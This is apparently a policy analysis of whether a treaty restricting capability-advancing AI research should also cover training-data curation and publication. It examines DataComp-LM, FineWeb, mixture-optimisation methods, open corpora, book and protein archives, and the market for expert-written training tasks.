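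A treaty that restricted research on algorithms but exempted data would have to settle this question, because developers would have a strong reason to describe new methods as data preparation. The wording on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website avoids the problem by covering both.

### What a ban without data work would miss

The table compares estimates of the share of software progress, measured in doublings, that came from data. The last column shows the share of past progress that would still have happened under a ban that covered only model research, if gains from data and gains from model research were independent.

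| Estimate | Gain from data | Other gains | Share from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, runs of 10^19 FLOP | 12 | 3.7 | 66% |
| Gundlach's post, models the size of GPT-2 | 2 to 4 | about 30 | 17 to 29% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, very small runs | about 3 | about 25 | 25% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 | about 3 | 3,360 | 12% |

The lower figures deserve limited weight, even though there are several of them. Gundlach and colleagues based the factor of 3 on their reading of other research, and they call it highly uncertain. The last three rows also combine data gains measured by test scores with other gains measured by loss. Patel and Han measured both kinds of gain on the same tests, so their estimate is the most direct, but it covers only small models and easy questions. None of the rows includes much synthetic or expert-written data. A share between a quarter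 and two thirds seems plausible for pretraining, though the evidence does not exclude values outside that range.

These estimates have very different implications for a ban. At Patel and Han's rate of 1.51-fold a year, data work alone would make training ten times more efficient in about five and a half years. At their combined rate for data and model research, it would take about five years, so a ban that exempted data would gain very little time. But if data contributed only a factor of 3 between 2012 and 2023, a tenfold gain from data alone would take about 23 years at that pace.

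Research bans may also be less necessary than their supporters think if a cap on compute itself slows progress in methods. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) uses figures from Gundlach and colleagues to estimate that efficiency at a fixed 10^18 FLOP doubled about every 13 months, compared with every 7 months when compute was growing. The slower rate makes a ban on new architectures less urgent, but the argument is weaker for data. Selecting good text helps small models most, and a cap would keep models relatively small, so data work could account for a larger share of the remaining progress than it does today.

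Past rates may not continue either. Patel and Han note that choosing among the same web pages can bring only limited gains. If synthetic data is a poor substitute for new text, progress in pretraining could stall even without a ban. But they also cite the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could do much of the work on data, since improving a corpus often means training small models on different versions and comparing the results. That could speed up data research considerably.

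A project proposed on Manifund, a website for funding research projects, would investigate some of these uncertainties directly. It would test both old and new data with both old and new algorithms at several scales, and compare training data generated by models of different ability. According to the proposal, if data alone gives a large gain in efficiency, plans for restricting AI research need to give more attention to data.

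## Filtering and mixing training data: DataComp-LM

To tell which of two training datasets is better, researchers have to train the same model in the same way on both. But developers often introduced a new dataset together with a new architecture or new settings, so nobody could tell which change had improved the model. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) presents a public testbed in which only the data varies.

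### A fixed pool and fixed recipes

The pool holds 240 trillion tokens from 200 billion web documents, taken from all of Common Crawl before 2023. Participants pick one of five scales, from a model with 412 million parameters to one with 6.9 billion. For each scale, Li and colleagues fix the architecture, training code, settings and number of training tokens. Participants may only filter the pool or mix in text from elsewhere.

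DataComp-LM then evaluates each trained model on 53 tests, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Most comparisons use a combined score called Core, which averages 22 of the tests on a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 100.

A run at the smallest scale takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP and one at the largest takes 1.1 × 10^22. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, only the largest would need approval, and it is only slightly above the threshold. Smaller runs can still help predict how well a curation method will work at larger scales. Across ten methods the team compared, scores for a model of 6.9 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at the smallest scale and 0.98 with scores at 2.8 billion parameters.

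### How the classifier chooses pages

Li and colleagues ran 416 experiments to build a dataset of their own. Some of the gains came from unglamorous steps. Extracting the text from raw web pages with a better program, instead of using the text that Common Crawl supplies, raised Core from 20.7 to 24.1 in a model of 1.4 billion parameters. The team then applied existing rules for removing spam, and deleted duplicates. The last step, a quality classifier, turned out to be the key one. It works as follows:

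1. Collect about 200,000 examples of good text. The team used instructions paired with answers, from a dataset called OpenHermes 2.5, and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.
2. Take about 200,000 random pages from the cleaned web text as examples of ordinary text.
3. Train fastText, a small program that classifies a text by its words and pairs of neighbouring words, to tell the two sets apart.
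4. Use it to score every page by how confident it is that the page belongs with the good examples.
5. Keep the top 10 per cent of pages and discard the rest.

The score measures resemblance to the chosen examples, so the choice of examples matters a great deal. A 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 41.0 on Core when the examples were the instructions and Reddit posts, while one trained with Wikipedia articles as the examples, and everything else the same, scored 35.7. The cut-off matters less, since keeping 20 per cent of pages instead of 10 lowered the Core score from 41.0 to 38.7.

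More elaborate filters did worse than fastText. In the smaller model, fastText raised the Core score from 27.5 without a quality filter to 30.2, while asking a language model whether each page was useful raised it to 28.6. Keeping the pages with the highest PageRank, a measure of how well linked a page is, lowered it to 26.1. Human judgements of quality did not help much either.

### How much compute the filter saved

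In their largest run, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.6 trillion tokens, which takes about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP by the standard formula. The model scored 64 per cent on MMLU, 6.6 percentage points more than MAP-Neo, the previous best model with open training data, and used 40 per cent less compute. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent with 6.6 times as much compute as the new model.

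These comparisons overstate the filter's effect. MAP-Neo and Llama 3 were trained with different recipes, and for this run the team also added code and mathematics datasets and ended training on a mixture that was 30 per cent mathematics.

Four shorter runs that the team did with a single recipe allow a fairer comparison. After training on 280 billion tokens, the model trained on the team's dataset scored 50.8 per cent on MMLU, against 37.3 per cent for the one trained on FineWeb-Edu, another web dataset. With 140 billion tokens, the team's dataset still gave 38.3 per cent, and it also beat FineWeb-Edu's 280-billion-token run on Core. Training the same model on half the tokens takes half the compute, so the compute-equivalent gain was at least 2, even over a heavily filtered dataset. Leaked test questions do not seem to explain the result, since deleting the MMLU questions and answer options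 that the team found in its dataset did not lower the score. The gain is mostly in language understanding, and Li and colleagues say that their models are weaker at code and mathematics.

### Finding the right proportions

After filtering, a developer still has to choose how to mix data sources, and intuition is a poor guide. Li and colleagues found that adding reputable sources such as Wikipedia and books raised Core by 2.2 points when the web text was weakly filtered, but lowered it by 1.2 points when the web text was well filtered.

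Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, automated the choice of mixture for an 8-billion-parameter model by using two models of 280 million parameters. They trained the first small model normally, as a reference. While training the second, they kept increasing the weight of the sources on which it lagged furthest behind the reference. They then averaged the source weights over that training run and used the result as the mixture for the large model, which matched the accuracy of one trained on the original mixture in 2.6 times fewer steps. The two small models took 8 per cent of the compute of the large run, so the method saved slightly more than half the compute overall. The original mixture was easy to beat, however, because the creators of the corpus, The Pile, had set its proportions by rule of thumb.

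Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, turned the choice into a prediction problem:

1. Draw 512 random mixtures of 17 sources and train a tiny model, with 1 million parameters, on each.
2. Measure each model's loss on a sample of web text, and fit an equation that predicts the loss from the mixture.
3. Use the equation to predict the loss for a very large number of other mixtures, and average the 100 best.
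4. Train the large model on that average.

The simplest version of the equation is linear:

predicted loss = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + ω₂x₂ + … + ω₁₇x₁₇

Here x₁ is the share of the first source and ω₁ is the amount by which that source raises or lowers the loss. A version that used decision trees predicted better, probably because the sources affect one another. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.97 with the actual results of 64 models a thousand times larger. Because of their different mixtures, the best of those models scored 14.6 points more than the worst on one test.

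Training all 512 tiny models took about 2 per cent of the compute needed to train one model with 1 billion parameters. The Olmo 3 team used much the same procedure in 2025, but predicted test results instead of loss.

### Gains that change with scale

Both methods assume that the best mixture for a small model is also the best for a large one. Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, give reasons to doubt it. This group, mostly at Meta, made 23 datasets from Common Crawl. They filtered or deduplicated 14 of them in different ways and had a language model rewrite text for the other nine. They trained over 2,000 models, with up to 8 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, and fitted a scaling law for each dataset:

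loss = A / (parameters)^α + B / (tokens)^β + E

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. Earlier research had found that changing the architecture mainly affects the coefficients, A and B. Ardalani and colleagues found that curation also changes the exponents, α and β.

The difference matters for anyone who wants to put a number on a dataset's value. Leaving E aside, the loss from the best use of compute C is roughly k / C^γ. If an old dataset has the constants k₁ and γ₁ and a new one k₂ and γ₂, the compute-equivalent gain is

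gain = (k₁ / k₂)^(1/γ₁) × C^(γ₂/γ₁ − 1)

If the exponents are equal, the last term is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If γ rises from 0.10 to 0.11, both within the range that Ardalani and colleagues found, the gain grows by a factor of about 1.6 each time compute increases a hundredfold. If γ falls, the gain shrinks and eventually becomes a loss. Their fitted curves often cross in this way, so that the best dataset at a small scale is not the best at a large one.

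Li and colleagues, by contrast, found that rankings hardly changed, but they compared fewer methods over a narrower range and ranked them by test scores instead of loss. Ardalani and colleagues extrapolated their curves far beyond their largest runs, which took about 10^22 FLOP, and some of their results look doubtful. They report that deleting exact duplicates removed 17 per cent of the text but cut the compute needed 100-fold. They also report that deleting near-duplicates as well cut it another 10-fold, which would make the total reduction 1,000-fold, but they give the total as 300-fold.

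Even so, an official could not rely on one small experiment to decide whether a filter "dramatically" reduces compute, as the draft treaty requires.

### Whether curation raises the ceiling

A better score from the same compute can mean that the model will end up better, or only that it is improving faster. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese retailer JD.com and the University of Oxford, distinguishes these two effects. Curation gives advancement if it improves the performance a model approaches as its training data grows without limit, and acceleration if the model reaches the same performance with less data. Curation can do both, but an advantage from acceleration alone eventually disappears.

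They argue that curation can advance capabilities only if the uncurated training data differs from the target, meaning the kind of text or task on which people will judge the model. If the two match, training on the uncurated data already minimises the loss on the target, and with enough data no other selection can do better. The difference must also be correctable, because a filter can only select data that is already in the pool.

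They work this out for a perceptron, a simple model that divides points into two classes with a straight boundary. The training labels follow one boundary and the target follows another, at an angle φ to it. Given unlimited data, the perceptron learns the training boundary and misclassifies a share φ/π of the target points. If a filter removes the examples whose labels conflict with the target, the learned boundary moves halfway towards the target boundary, and the error falls to φ/2π. At an angle of 36 degrees, filtering reduces the error from 20 per cent to 10, which no amount of unfiltered data could do. At an angle of zero, filtering cannot help when data is unlimited.

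For language models, nobody can observe the gap directly, so Wang and colleagues propose an estimate, Δ. They train one model on the uncurated data and subtract its loss on that data from its loss on the target. Some text is simply harder to predict, so they make the same subtraction for a reference model that did not learn from the data:

d = loss on target − loss on training data

Δ = |d(trained model) − d(reference model)|

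With several sources, they weight the losses by each source's share and add up the differences. They count Δ as a real gap if it is more than three standard deviations above its average in runs known to have no gap. In their tests, a tenth of a training run was enough to tell whether there was a gap.

They then trained models of 160 million parameters on seven sources of text, and compared mixing the sources in equal shares with five methods of optimising the mixture, including the one by Liu and colleagues. The scores are perplexities, which measure how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

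| Setting | Δ | Equal shares | Optimised mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target matches the training data | 0.076 | 19.71 | 19.66 to 20.17 |
| Target is a source missing from the training data | 0.468 | 49.19 | 40.17 to 41.08 |
| Small sources run out and repeat | 0.649 | 28.60 | 26.02 to 28.24 |

In the first setting, the mixture from Liu and colleagues' method led by 3.5 points partway through training, but the lead was gone by the end. The gains lasted in the other two settings.

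A second experiment selected 60 per cent of a pool of mathematical web pages for further training of a 1.1-billion-parameter model. When the examples guiding the selection were more pages of the same kind, no method clearly beat using the whole pool, which gave an average of 17.2 per cent on eight mathematics tests. With only those examples changed, to a collection of worked problems, the best method reached 31.3 per cent on the same tests. Li and colleagues made a similar change when they replaced Wikipedia with simple explanations.

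The theory is convincing for the case it describes, and the negative result makes it more credible, since two of the methods that failed to help without a gap were the lead author's own. The experiments are less conclusive about longer training. Based on the settings Wang and colleagues list, each mixture run processed only about 0.66 billion tokens, or about four per parameter in the small model, whereas the testbed of Li and colleagues uses at least 20 per parameter. A gain that lasts to the end of such a short run may still fade with more training. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a Δ near zero does not prove there is no gap.

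### What each answer would mean for a restriction

Acceleration counts as capability-advancing as well as advancement, because it saves compute, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has wording for both.

Without a limit on compute, the distinction between acceleration and advancement still matters a good deal. For a leading developer who can keep training, acceleration only saves compute, while advancement improves its best model. But if a cap stops training partway, data that lets a model learn faster leaves the developer with a better model. The mixture that was 3.5 points ahead in the middle of the run would have produced the better model if an inspector had stopped the run then. Acceleration can therefore weaken a cap even if its advantage fades by the end of a full run.

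Advancement is probably also common. Developers want models that answer questions and write working programs, but a random sample of the web contains few examples of either, so developers usually have a gap to correct. Wang and colleagues therefore include the classifier of Li and colleagues among the methods that can advance a model. They also find a gap when developers repeat scarce sources, which becomes more likely as the available text runs out.

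On their account, whether a filter can advance a model depends on the target, so the same code may advance a model for one purpose but not for another. Officials could estimate Δ with few resources, but only if the developer truthfully told them the target.

### Claims from companies that sell or promote curation

Some of the largest claimed savings in training compute come from companies with a commercial interest in them. *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), from the data curation company DatologyAI, reports that its curated data brought models that process images and text close to leading ones of similar size with up to about 150 times less training compute. The leading models had different recipes and extensive post-training, so this figure does not isolate the effect of the data. With the recipe and compute held fixed, the company's data raised the average score on 20 tests by 11.7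 percentage points. That is still a large gain, but the company counts synthetic data as part of curation. These commercial interests also overlap somewhat with the wider field, since one of *DataComp-LM*'s many co-authors lists DatologyAI as an affiliation.

In *FLUX* (2026), a team at Blubridge reports that its filtering pipeline needs 34.4 per cent less compute than that of Li and colleagues to reach the same combined score. On MMLU, where guessing would give 25 per cent, the two score 32.14 and 31.98 per cent. The team also trained one of its classifiers to find pages that resemble practice questions from the nine tests it used for evaluation. In the terms of Wang and colleagues, it used the tests themselves to correct a gap, so the saving may be smaller on other tasks. Officials who took such figures at face value would classify much modest work as dramatic.

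### Is filtering just ordinary data science?

One could object that a restriction on any of this would ban a standard office tool, because fastText is a general program for sorting text. The Blubridge team uses it to recognise English as well as to judge quality. The same code could filter spam if its training examples included junk mail, or remove hazardous pages from a model's training data if they included instructions for making nerve agents.

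The objection is right about the program, but Li and colleagues' contribution was to find which examples and which cut-off produce the most capable general model. They did this by training hundreds of models and comparing their scores. The maker of a spam filter normally checks how much spam it catches, and doesn't need to train a language model on what is left. A restriction could therefore apply to research that chooses data by the general performance of the models trained on it. It would not cover hospitals, libraries or most filters for spam or hazardous material, which their makers can test on labelled pages.

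The line would not be clear, because filters with an innocent purpose also affect capability. In one of the fits by Ardalani and colleagues, removing offensive pages raised α from 0.26 to 0.44, so models gained more from being larger, but it lowered β from 0.23 to 0.18, so they gained less from additional text. A developer could also describe a quality filter as a spam filter, and much of the text it removed would be spam. Filters for hazardous text are easier to defend because they are meant to make a model less able in one area, but a developer could use the same classifier to collect the hazardous pages instead of discarding them.

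A rule based on how researchers test a filter would also come too late for results that are already public. Li and colleagues released their data, models and software in 2024. Two years later, the Blubridge team took the released classifier, made its cut-off stricter, and used it as half of their own quality filter.

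## Publishing curated training datasets: FineWeb

The Blubridge team could reuse another group's classifier because that group had published it. Many developers don't publish such work. In 2024, for example, Meta released the parameters of its Llama 3 models but not their training text. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes curation methods as closely guarded trade secrets and mentions concerns about a growing gap between what companies and the public know. To narrow that gap, Penedo and colleagues built a large open dataset at Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets.

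### What Hugging Face released

FineWeb came out in April 2024. It contains 15 trillion tokens of English text from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, and takes up about 44 terabytes. FineWeb-Edu, which followed within two months, contains the 1.3 trillion tokens that a classifier rated as most educational. A less strictly filtered version has 5.4 trillion tokens. The licence lets anyone use and redistribute the data.

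The team also published its text-processing code, the educational classifier, the classifier's training labels, and the small models from its ablations, which are experiments that add or remove one step of a process to measure its effect. For each version of the dataset, the team trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters on different random samples and averaged their scores on eight tests. Most runs used 28 billion tokens, and some used 350 billion.

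The ablations involved training more than 70 models and took about 80,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. That would cost about $160,000 at $2 an hour, the price that Ettinger and colleagues use for Olmo 3. Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a longer account of the work, also describes a comparison of the 96 snapshots that used 192 models and over 60,000 H100-hours. The paper's total probably excludes this comparison, since its model count is far lower. Even the longest ablation took only about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP by the standard formula, so none of these runs would need approval under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

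### Labels from a language model

To make FineWeb-Edu, the team used Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They prompted it to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it would not favour highly technical pages, such as research paper abstracts. The team trained a small classifier on 410,000 of these scores and checked it against the other 50,000. Running the classifier on all of FineWeb took 6,000 H100-hours. The team kept pages that scored at least 3, which removed 92 per cent of the text. Training the classifier was a limited form of distillation, because it transferred one kind of judgement from a model with 70 billion parameters to one with about 100 million.

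A model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 37 per cent on MMLU, compared with 33 per cent for a model trained on the same amount of FineWeb. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, so the margin over chance rose from 8 points to 12. The FineWeb-Edu model had already reached 33.6 per cent after 38 billion tokens, so the educational filter had a compute-equivalent gain of about 9 on MMLU. The filter also raised the score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46 to 57 per cent, but slightly lowered it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to descriptions of everyday situations.

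### What others built with it

Hugging Face's *FineWeb-Edu* page lists about 327,000 downloads, though one user can account for many. Oumi, a library of training software, has built-in support for the dataset. FineWeb2 extends the approach to other languages. An entry in a Danish government data catalogue, *fineweb 2* (2025), directs people to it.

For *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) at Nvidia used only part of the release. They had two other language models score the same 460,000 pages and used the scores to train two new classifiers, much as Hugging Face had done. They combined these with the fastText classifier from Li and colleagues, giving each page the highest of its three scores. They processed Common Crawl again themselves with a different text extractor, which yielded about 29 per cent more high-quality text, as judged by the FineWeb-Edu classifier. They also had a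 12-billion-parameter model rewrite pages or turn them into questions and answers. The published dataset has 4.4 trillion tokens of original text and 1.9 trillion of synthetic text.

Nvidia compared three datasets released in 2024 by training models with 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens. The models scored 42.9 per cent on MMLU with FineWeb-Edu, 53.4 with the dataset from Li and colleagues, and 59.0 with the best part of Nemotron-CC.

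Some open data also went into a much larger model. DatologyAI's *Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* (2026) describes a corpus made entirely from public sources. The English text came from FineWeb, Nemotron-CC and the dataset by Li and colleagues, and the rest from FineWeb2. The corpus supplied part of the training data for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses 13 billion of them for each token. Training it on 17 trillion tokens would have taken about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than the proposed treaty would allow.

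### Open corpora in 2025 and 2026

The Allen Institute for AI has gone further than Hugging Face by publishing the data for every stage of training. The institute took the web pages for its earlier model, OLMo 2, from the dataset by Li and colleagues, as *OLMo-Detect* describes. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released a new pool of 9 trillion cleaned tokens, the mixture they selected from it, the midtraining and post-training data, and the training logs. They put the cost of the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at $2.75 million, excluding the research behind the recipe.

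An extended version of that model was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3 32B, an Alibaba model with open parameters but private training data. It scores higher than Qwen on the 2025 AIME (78.1 per cent to 70.9 per cent) but lower on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions (57.5 per cent to 67.3 per cent).

The non-profit research group EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile in June 2025 as an attempt to avoid copyright problems. It contains about 8 terabytes of public-domain or openly licensed text. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on it performed about as well as Meta's first two generations of Llama models trained with similar compute. They were well behind the best small models of 2025, but they showed that training a useful model does not require unlicensed text.

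### Data, recipe and evidence

A release like FineWeb gives other developers the data, the recipe for making it, and evidence that the recipe works. They could use each of these on its own.

FineWeb saves its users the work of processing the web. *FLUX* reports that the FineWeb pipeline needs about 301 hours of processor time per terabyte of input. Common Crawl snapshots take up tens of terabytes each even when compressed, so repeating the work for all 96 would probably take one to three million processor hours. At a few cents an hour for ordinary processors, that might cost around $100,000, plus the salaries of engineers who can handle an archive that large. A university group with no such engineers can download FineWeb and begin training.

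The recipe's code saves less work, because the paper lists the filters and their thresholds, and a competent engineer could rewrite the programs. The code is most useful for processing new snapshots or adapting the method to another language.

The evidence cost at least $160,000 in chip time and includes results that other developers would not have guessed. The team first removed near-duplicates across all 96 snapshots together, which left 4 trillion tokens but barely improved the models. In one old snapshot, the text they kept was worse than the text they removed. Removing duplicates within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and produced much better models. Developers who read this can avoid several expensive failures. This may not apply to every pipeline, though, since Su and colleagues later removed duplicates across the whole archive and still produced a better dataset.

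The dataset itself saves small groups the most work, but large developers probably benefit most from the published evidence. Nvidia had the computers to process the web again, and chose to, but it relied on Hugging Face's findings about how to grade pages. A restriction that covered datasets but not papers would therefore do little to slow the largest developers, who can use the findings to build their own corpus.

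### The case for treating publication as a capability input

Hugging Face aims to make training easier for others. It writes on the *FineWeb* dataset page that publishing the dataset will "help alleviate the costs of dataset curation, both in time and in compute". This is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues describe. Developers can also build on each other's published improvements, as Nvidia did when it used two earlier classifiers.

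Publication is also very hard to reverse, whereas a company can withdraw a model that it offers only through its own servers. In January 2025 Hugging Face removed some websites from FineWeb after receiving a cease-and-desist notice, but according to the dataset's page, previous versions remain available. Deleting those versions would not have affected copies that people had already saved elsewhere. At least one other dataset on Hugging Face already includes pages from FineWeb-Edu.

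### The case for open data

Defenders of open datasets can reply that leading laboratories already have better ones. The history of FineWeb-Edu partly supports this. According to Hugging Face, Meta and Microsoft had used language models to help select training text for Llama 3 and Phi-3, but had not released their classifiers or the filtered data. Publishing FineWeb-Edu therefore mostly spread a technique that large companies already had.

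But private data is not always better. Su and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, nearly half of them from Nemotron-CC. It scored 70.3 per cent on MMLU, against 65.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens, although its average over ten tests was only half a point higher. A leading laboratory can also add any public data to its private data, so a published dataset can raise the frontier if it contains something the laboratory had not found itself.

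Open data has other benefits that have little to do with making models more capable, such as auditing. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) looks for the training text that influences how confident models claim to be. The researchers could search a public index of the pretraining text for OLMo models, but only the post-training data for models based on Llama 3.

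Open data also makes results easier to reproduce. Ettinger and colleagues point out that when a model's earlier training data is secret, reinforcement learning researchers cannot tell whether the model learned to solve a problem or had already seen the answer. In some experiments with such models, meaningless rewards worked as well as correct ones. The team therefore published a version of its reinforcement learning data that excludes any overlap with the earlier training data.

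Copyright holders can search FineWeb for their sites because each page comes with its web address. With a private corpus, they may have to rely on statistical tests that try to infer from a model's behaviour whether it trained on a given text. Researchers can check how well those tests work only on models with known training data, which is why *OLMo-Detect* uses OLMo 2.

Safety researchers use open data too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studies whether text about AI in the training data affects how closely a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. For post-training, the researchers used the published Olmo 3 procedure, with 2.1 million worked examples and 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

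Most of this work needs open, well-documented training data, but not necessarily the best available. A ban on publishing better corpora would therefore harm it less than a ban on all open corpora. The narrower ban would still do some harm, because findings about old, weak models may not apply to new ones, and copyright holders need to know what current models were trained on.

### What a ban could still achieve

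A ban on publication could not make training data scarce. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run that used the full 10^24 FLOP that Scher and colleagues would allow would train a model with about 91 billion parameters on 1.8 trillion tokens. FineWeb alone contains eight times as much text. Developers who train small models for longer would need more data, but existing open corpora would still be enough for most runs under the cap.

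A ban on publication could stop new releases. FineWeb had grown to 18.5 trillion tokens by July 2025 as Hugging Face added newer snapshots, but stopping these additions would achieve little, since anyone can run the published code on new pages. A ban would have a greater effect on improvements in method. If governments had banned publication in mid-2024, Nvidia could still have built Nemotron-CC for itself, but other developers would not have received the data or learned how Nvidia made it. A ban would slow the spread of better curation more than it would slow the companies doing the research, though those companies might also share less with one another.

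Governments could also allow limited publication, such as small samples. Ettinger and colleagues offer a sample of 150 billion tokens for researchers with little compute. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model using about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level at which the draft treaty requires approval. But developers can repeat text about four times before the benefit drops noticeably, so the sample would support larger runs.

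A sample of a dataset also reveals much of how the dataset's creators chose the text. Li and colleagues needed only about 200,000 examples of good pages to train the classifier that selected their dataset. Anyone with a sample of a well-filtered corpus could train a similar classifier and use it to search Common Crawl for the rest. A public search index that returned only short passages would reveal less and be enough for some audits, but researchers could not train models on it.

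## Collecting new data: books, proteins and expert-written tasks

Filtering can only select from pages that are already online, so teaching a model anything else requires new data. People outside AI collect a lot of it for their own reasons, as when biologists measure proteins or libraries scan books. Other data is useful only for training or testing AI models, such as the exercises that companies pay doctors and lawyers to write. A restriction on capability-advancing research would have to draw a line somewhere between these two kinds of data collection.

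### The Protein Data Bank

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, or structure, which largely determines what the protein does. The Protein Data Bank is the world's single archive of the structures that researchers have worked out by experiment. According to *RCSB PDB web portal RCSB.org for biotechnology research*, about 60,000 biologists have contributed to it over nearly 55 years. It holds more than 250,000 structures, which anyone may use for free and for any purpose.

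Google DeepMind used the Protein Data Bank archive to train AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Most of the training structures came from X-ray experiments, according to *NMR Spectroscopy for the Validation of AlphaFold2 Structures*. Two of AlphaFold's creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who designs new proteins by computer. Liang and Zardecki (2025), who work for the archive, write in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)* that the prize-winning work "depended critically" on open access to it, and the claim is hard to dispute.

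The benefits have been in biology. *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024) describes researchers using the program to speed up experiments and build new tools. AlphaFold cannot write an essay or a computer program. A language model would probably learn little outside biology from the Protein Data Bank, since the entries are mostly coordinates of atoms. Few people would want a restriction on AI research to cover the archive, although it is one of the most valuable training datasets.

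### Harvard's library books

Google began scanning Harvard Library's books in 2006. In 2025, a group at the Harvard Law School Library retrieved the scans and released the text of every volume it believed to be out of copyright. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) reports 983,004 volumes and 242 billion tokens, in more than 250 languages. Most of the books date from 1820 to 1920. The group wanted to make the collection easier for people to search and read, and to give AI developers well-documented training data.

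The collection is less than 2 per cent the size of FineWeb. But more than 629,000 of its volumes are over 100,000 tokens long, so they suit training on long documents, which many models handle badly.

*Institutional Books — Enriched Text* (Lowry-Duda, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2026) lists three models trained on the books. TypewriterLM, with 7.2 billion parameters, was trained only on English text published before 1913, 97.7 per cent of it from Harvard. A larger model, talkie-1930, has a 1930 cutoff. Both were deliberately trained without modern text, so neither is likely to advance the frontier. The third, K2-V2, is a general reasoning model whose developers used the books as long documents in midtraining, alongside other data, so its scores do not isolate the effect of the books.

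Lowry-Duda and colleagues also released a cleaner version of the text. They removed page numbers and running headers, and labelled indexes, languages and duplicate paragraphs so that users could decide what to keep. This work would be useful to both historians and AI developers.

### Building a corpus in thirteen languages

UberWeb, the multilingual project by the curation company DatologyAI, is closer to frontier research because the company intended it for general models. DatologyAI started from public web datasets, without collecting new text, and built a separate selection process for each of 13 languages other than English. The amount of available text varied widely, with about a trillion tokens of Russian but only 25 billion of Hindi. The company also used models to rewrite and translate text, and over 8 trillion of the final 20 trillion tokens are synthetic.

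*Insights from Multilingual Curation for a 20-Trillion-Token Dataset* reports controlled tests on models with 3 billion parameters, each trained on equal parts English and one other language. Curating both halves raised scores in the other language by an average of 16.9 per cent relative to the starting data. When the English half was already curated, curating the other half raised English scores by 1.2 per cent, which would turn a score of 50 into 50.6. This gain is tiny, but it appeared with 12 of the 13 languages, so it is probably real.

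The company also claims that its models match the multilingual performance of others with 4 to 10 times less training compute. In the tenfold case, its model beat a 1.2-billion-parameter model that another developer had trained on 28 trillion tokens. Developers train small models well past the point where extra training is an efficient way to improve them, because small models cost less to run. Some of the saving therefore comes from the choice of comparison model.

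Most of the measured benefit goes to people who use AI in languages other than English. A restriction that covered this work would hurt them most, while leading developers would lose only a small improvement in English.

### Tasks that specialists write for AI developers

Developers buy much of their expert-written data from specialist companies. One, Mercor, raised $750 million in November 2026 at a valuation of $20 billion, according to CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026). NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* cites an estimate that values Mercor's rival Surge AI at about $24 billion. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims gross sales of $250 million in the latest month, an annual rate of $3 billion.

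About two-thirds of Mercor's revenue goes to the experts, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by *The Information*. The same account reports revenue of $614 million for the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from companies that build foundation models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Swedish business site Dagens PS reports in *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* that Mercor advertises $110 to $250 an hour for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. Its average is $111, compared with $31 for AI trainers in general. The experts write clinical cases, legal questions or mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correct its answer.

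Foody (2026) says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor's network has more than five million experts, but most of them cannot be doing much work. Mercor says it pays them over $4 million a day. At $111 an hour, that buys about 13 million hours a year, equivalent to roughly 6,600 full-time workers. Nobody outside these companies knows how many tasks they have produced, because most of the data is private.

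Surge AI has published one test of what such data can do. *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated online shop for computer parts, with customers, orders, warranties and 23 software tools. Specialists wrote support tasks for it, each with a rubric listing what a correct response must contain. For example, the response might have to point out that a power supply is too weak for a graphics card.

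The team trained GLM 4.6, an open-weight model, on 1,000 of these tasks. The model attempted each task 16 times, a second model checked the responses against the rubric, and the reward was the share of items satisfied. The team then tested it on 150 unseen tasks from the same shop and on outside tests:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen tasks in the same shop | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| Customer service in another simulated shop | 68.7% | 76.1% |
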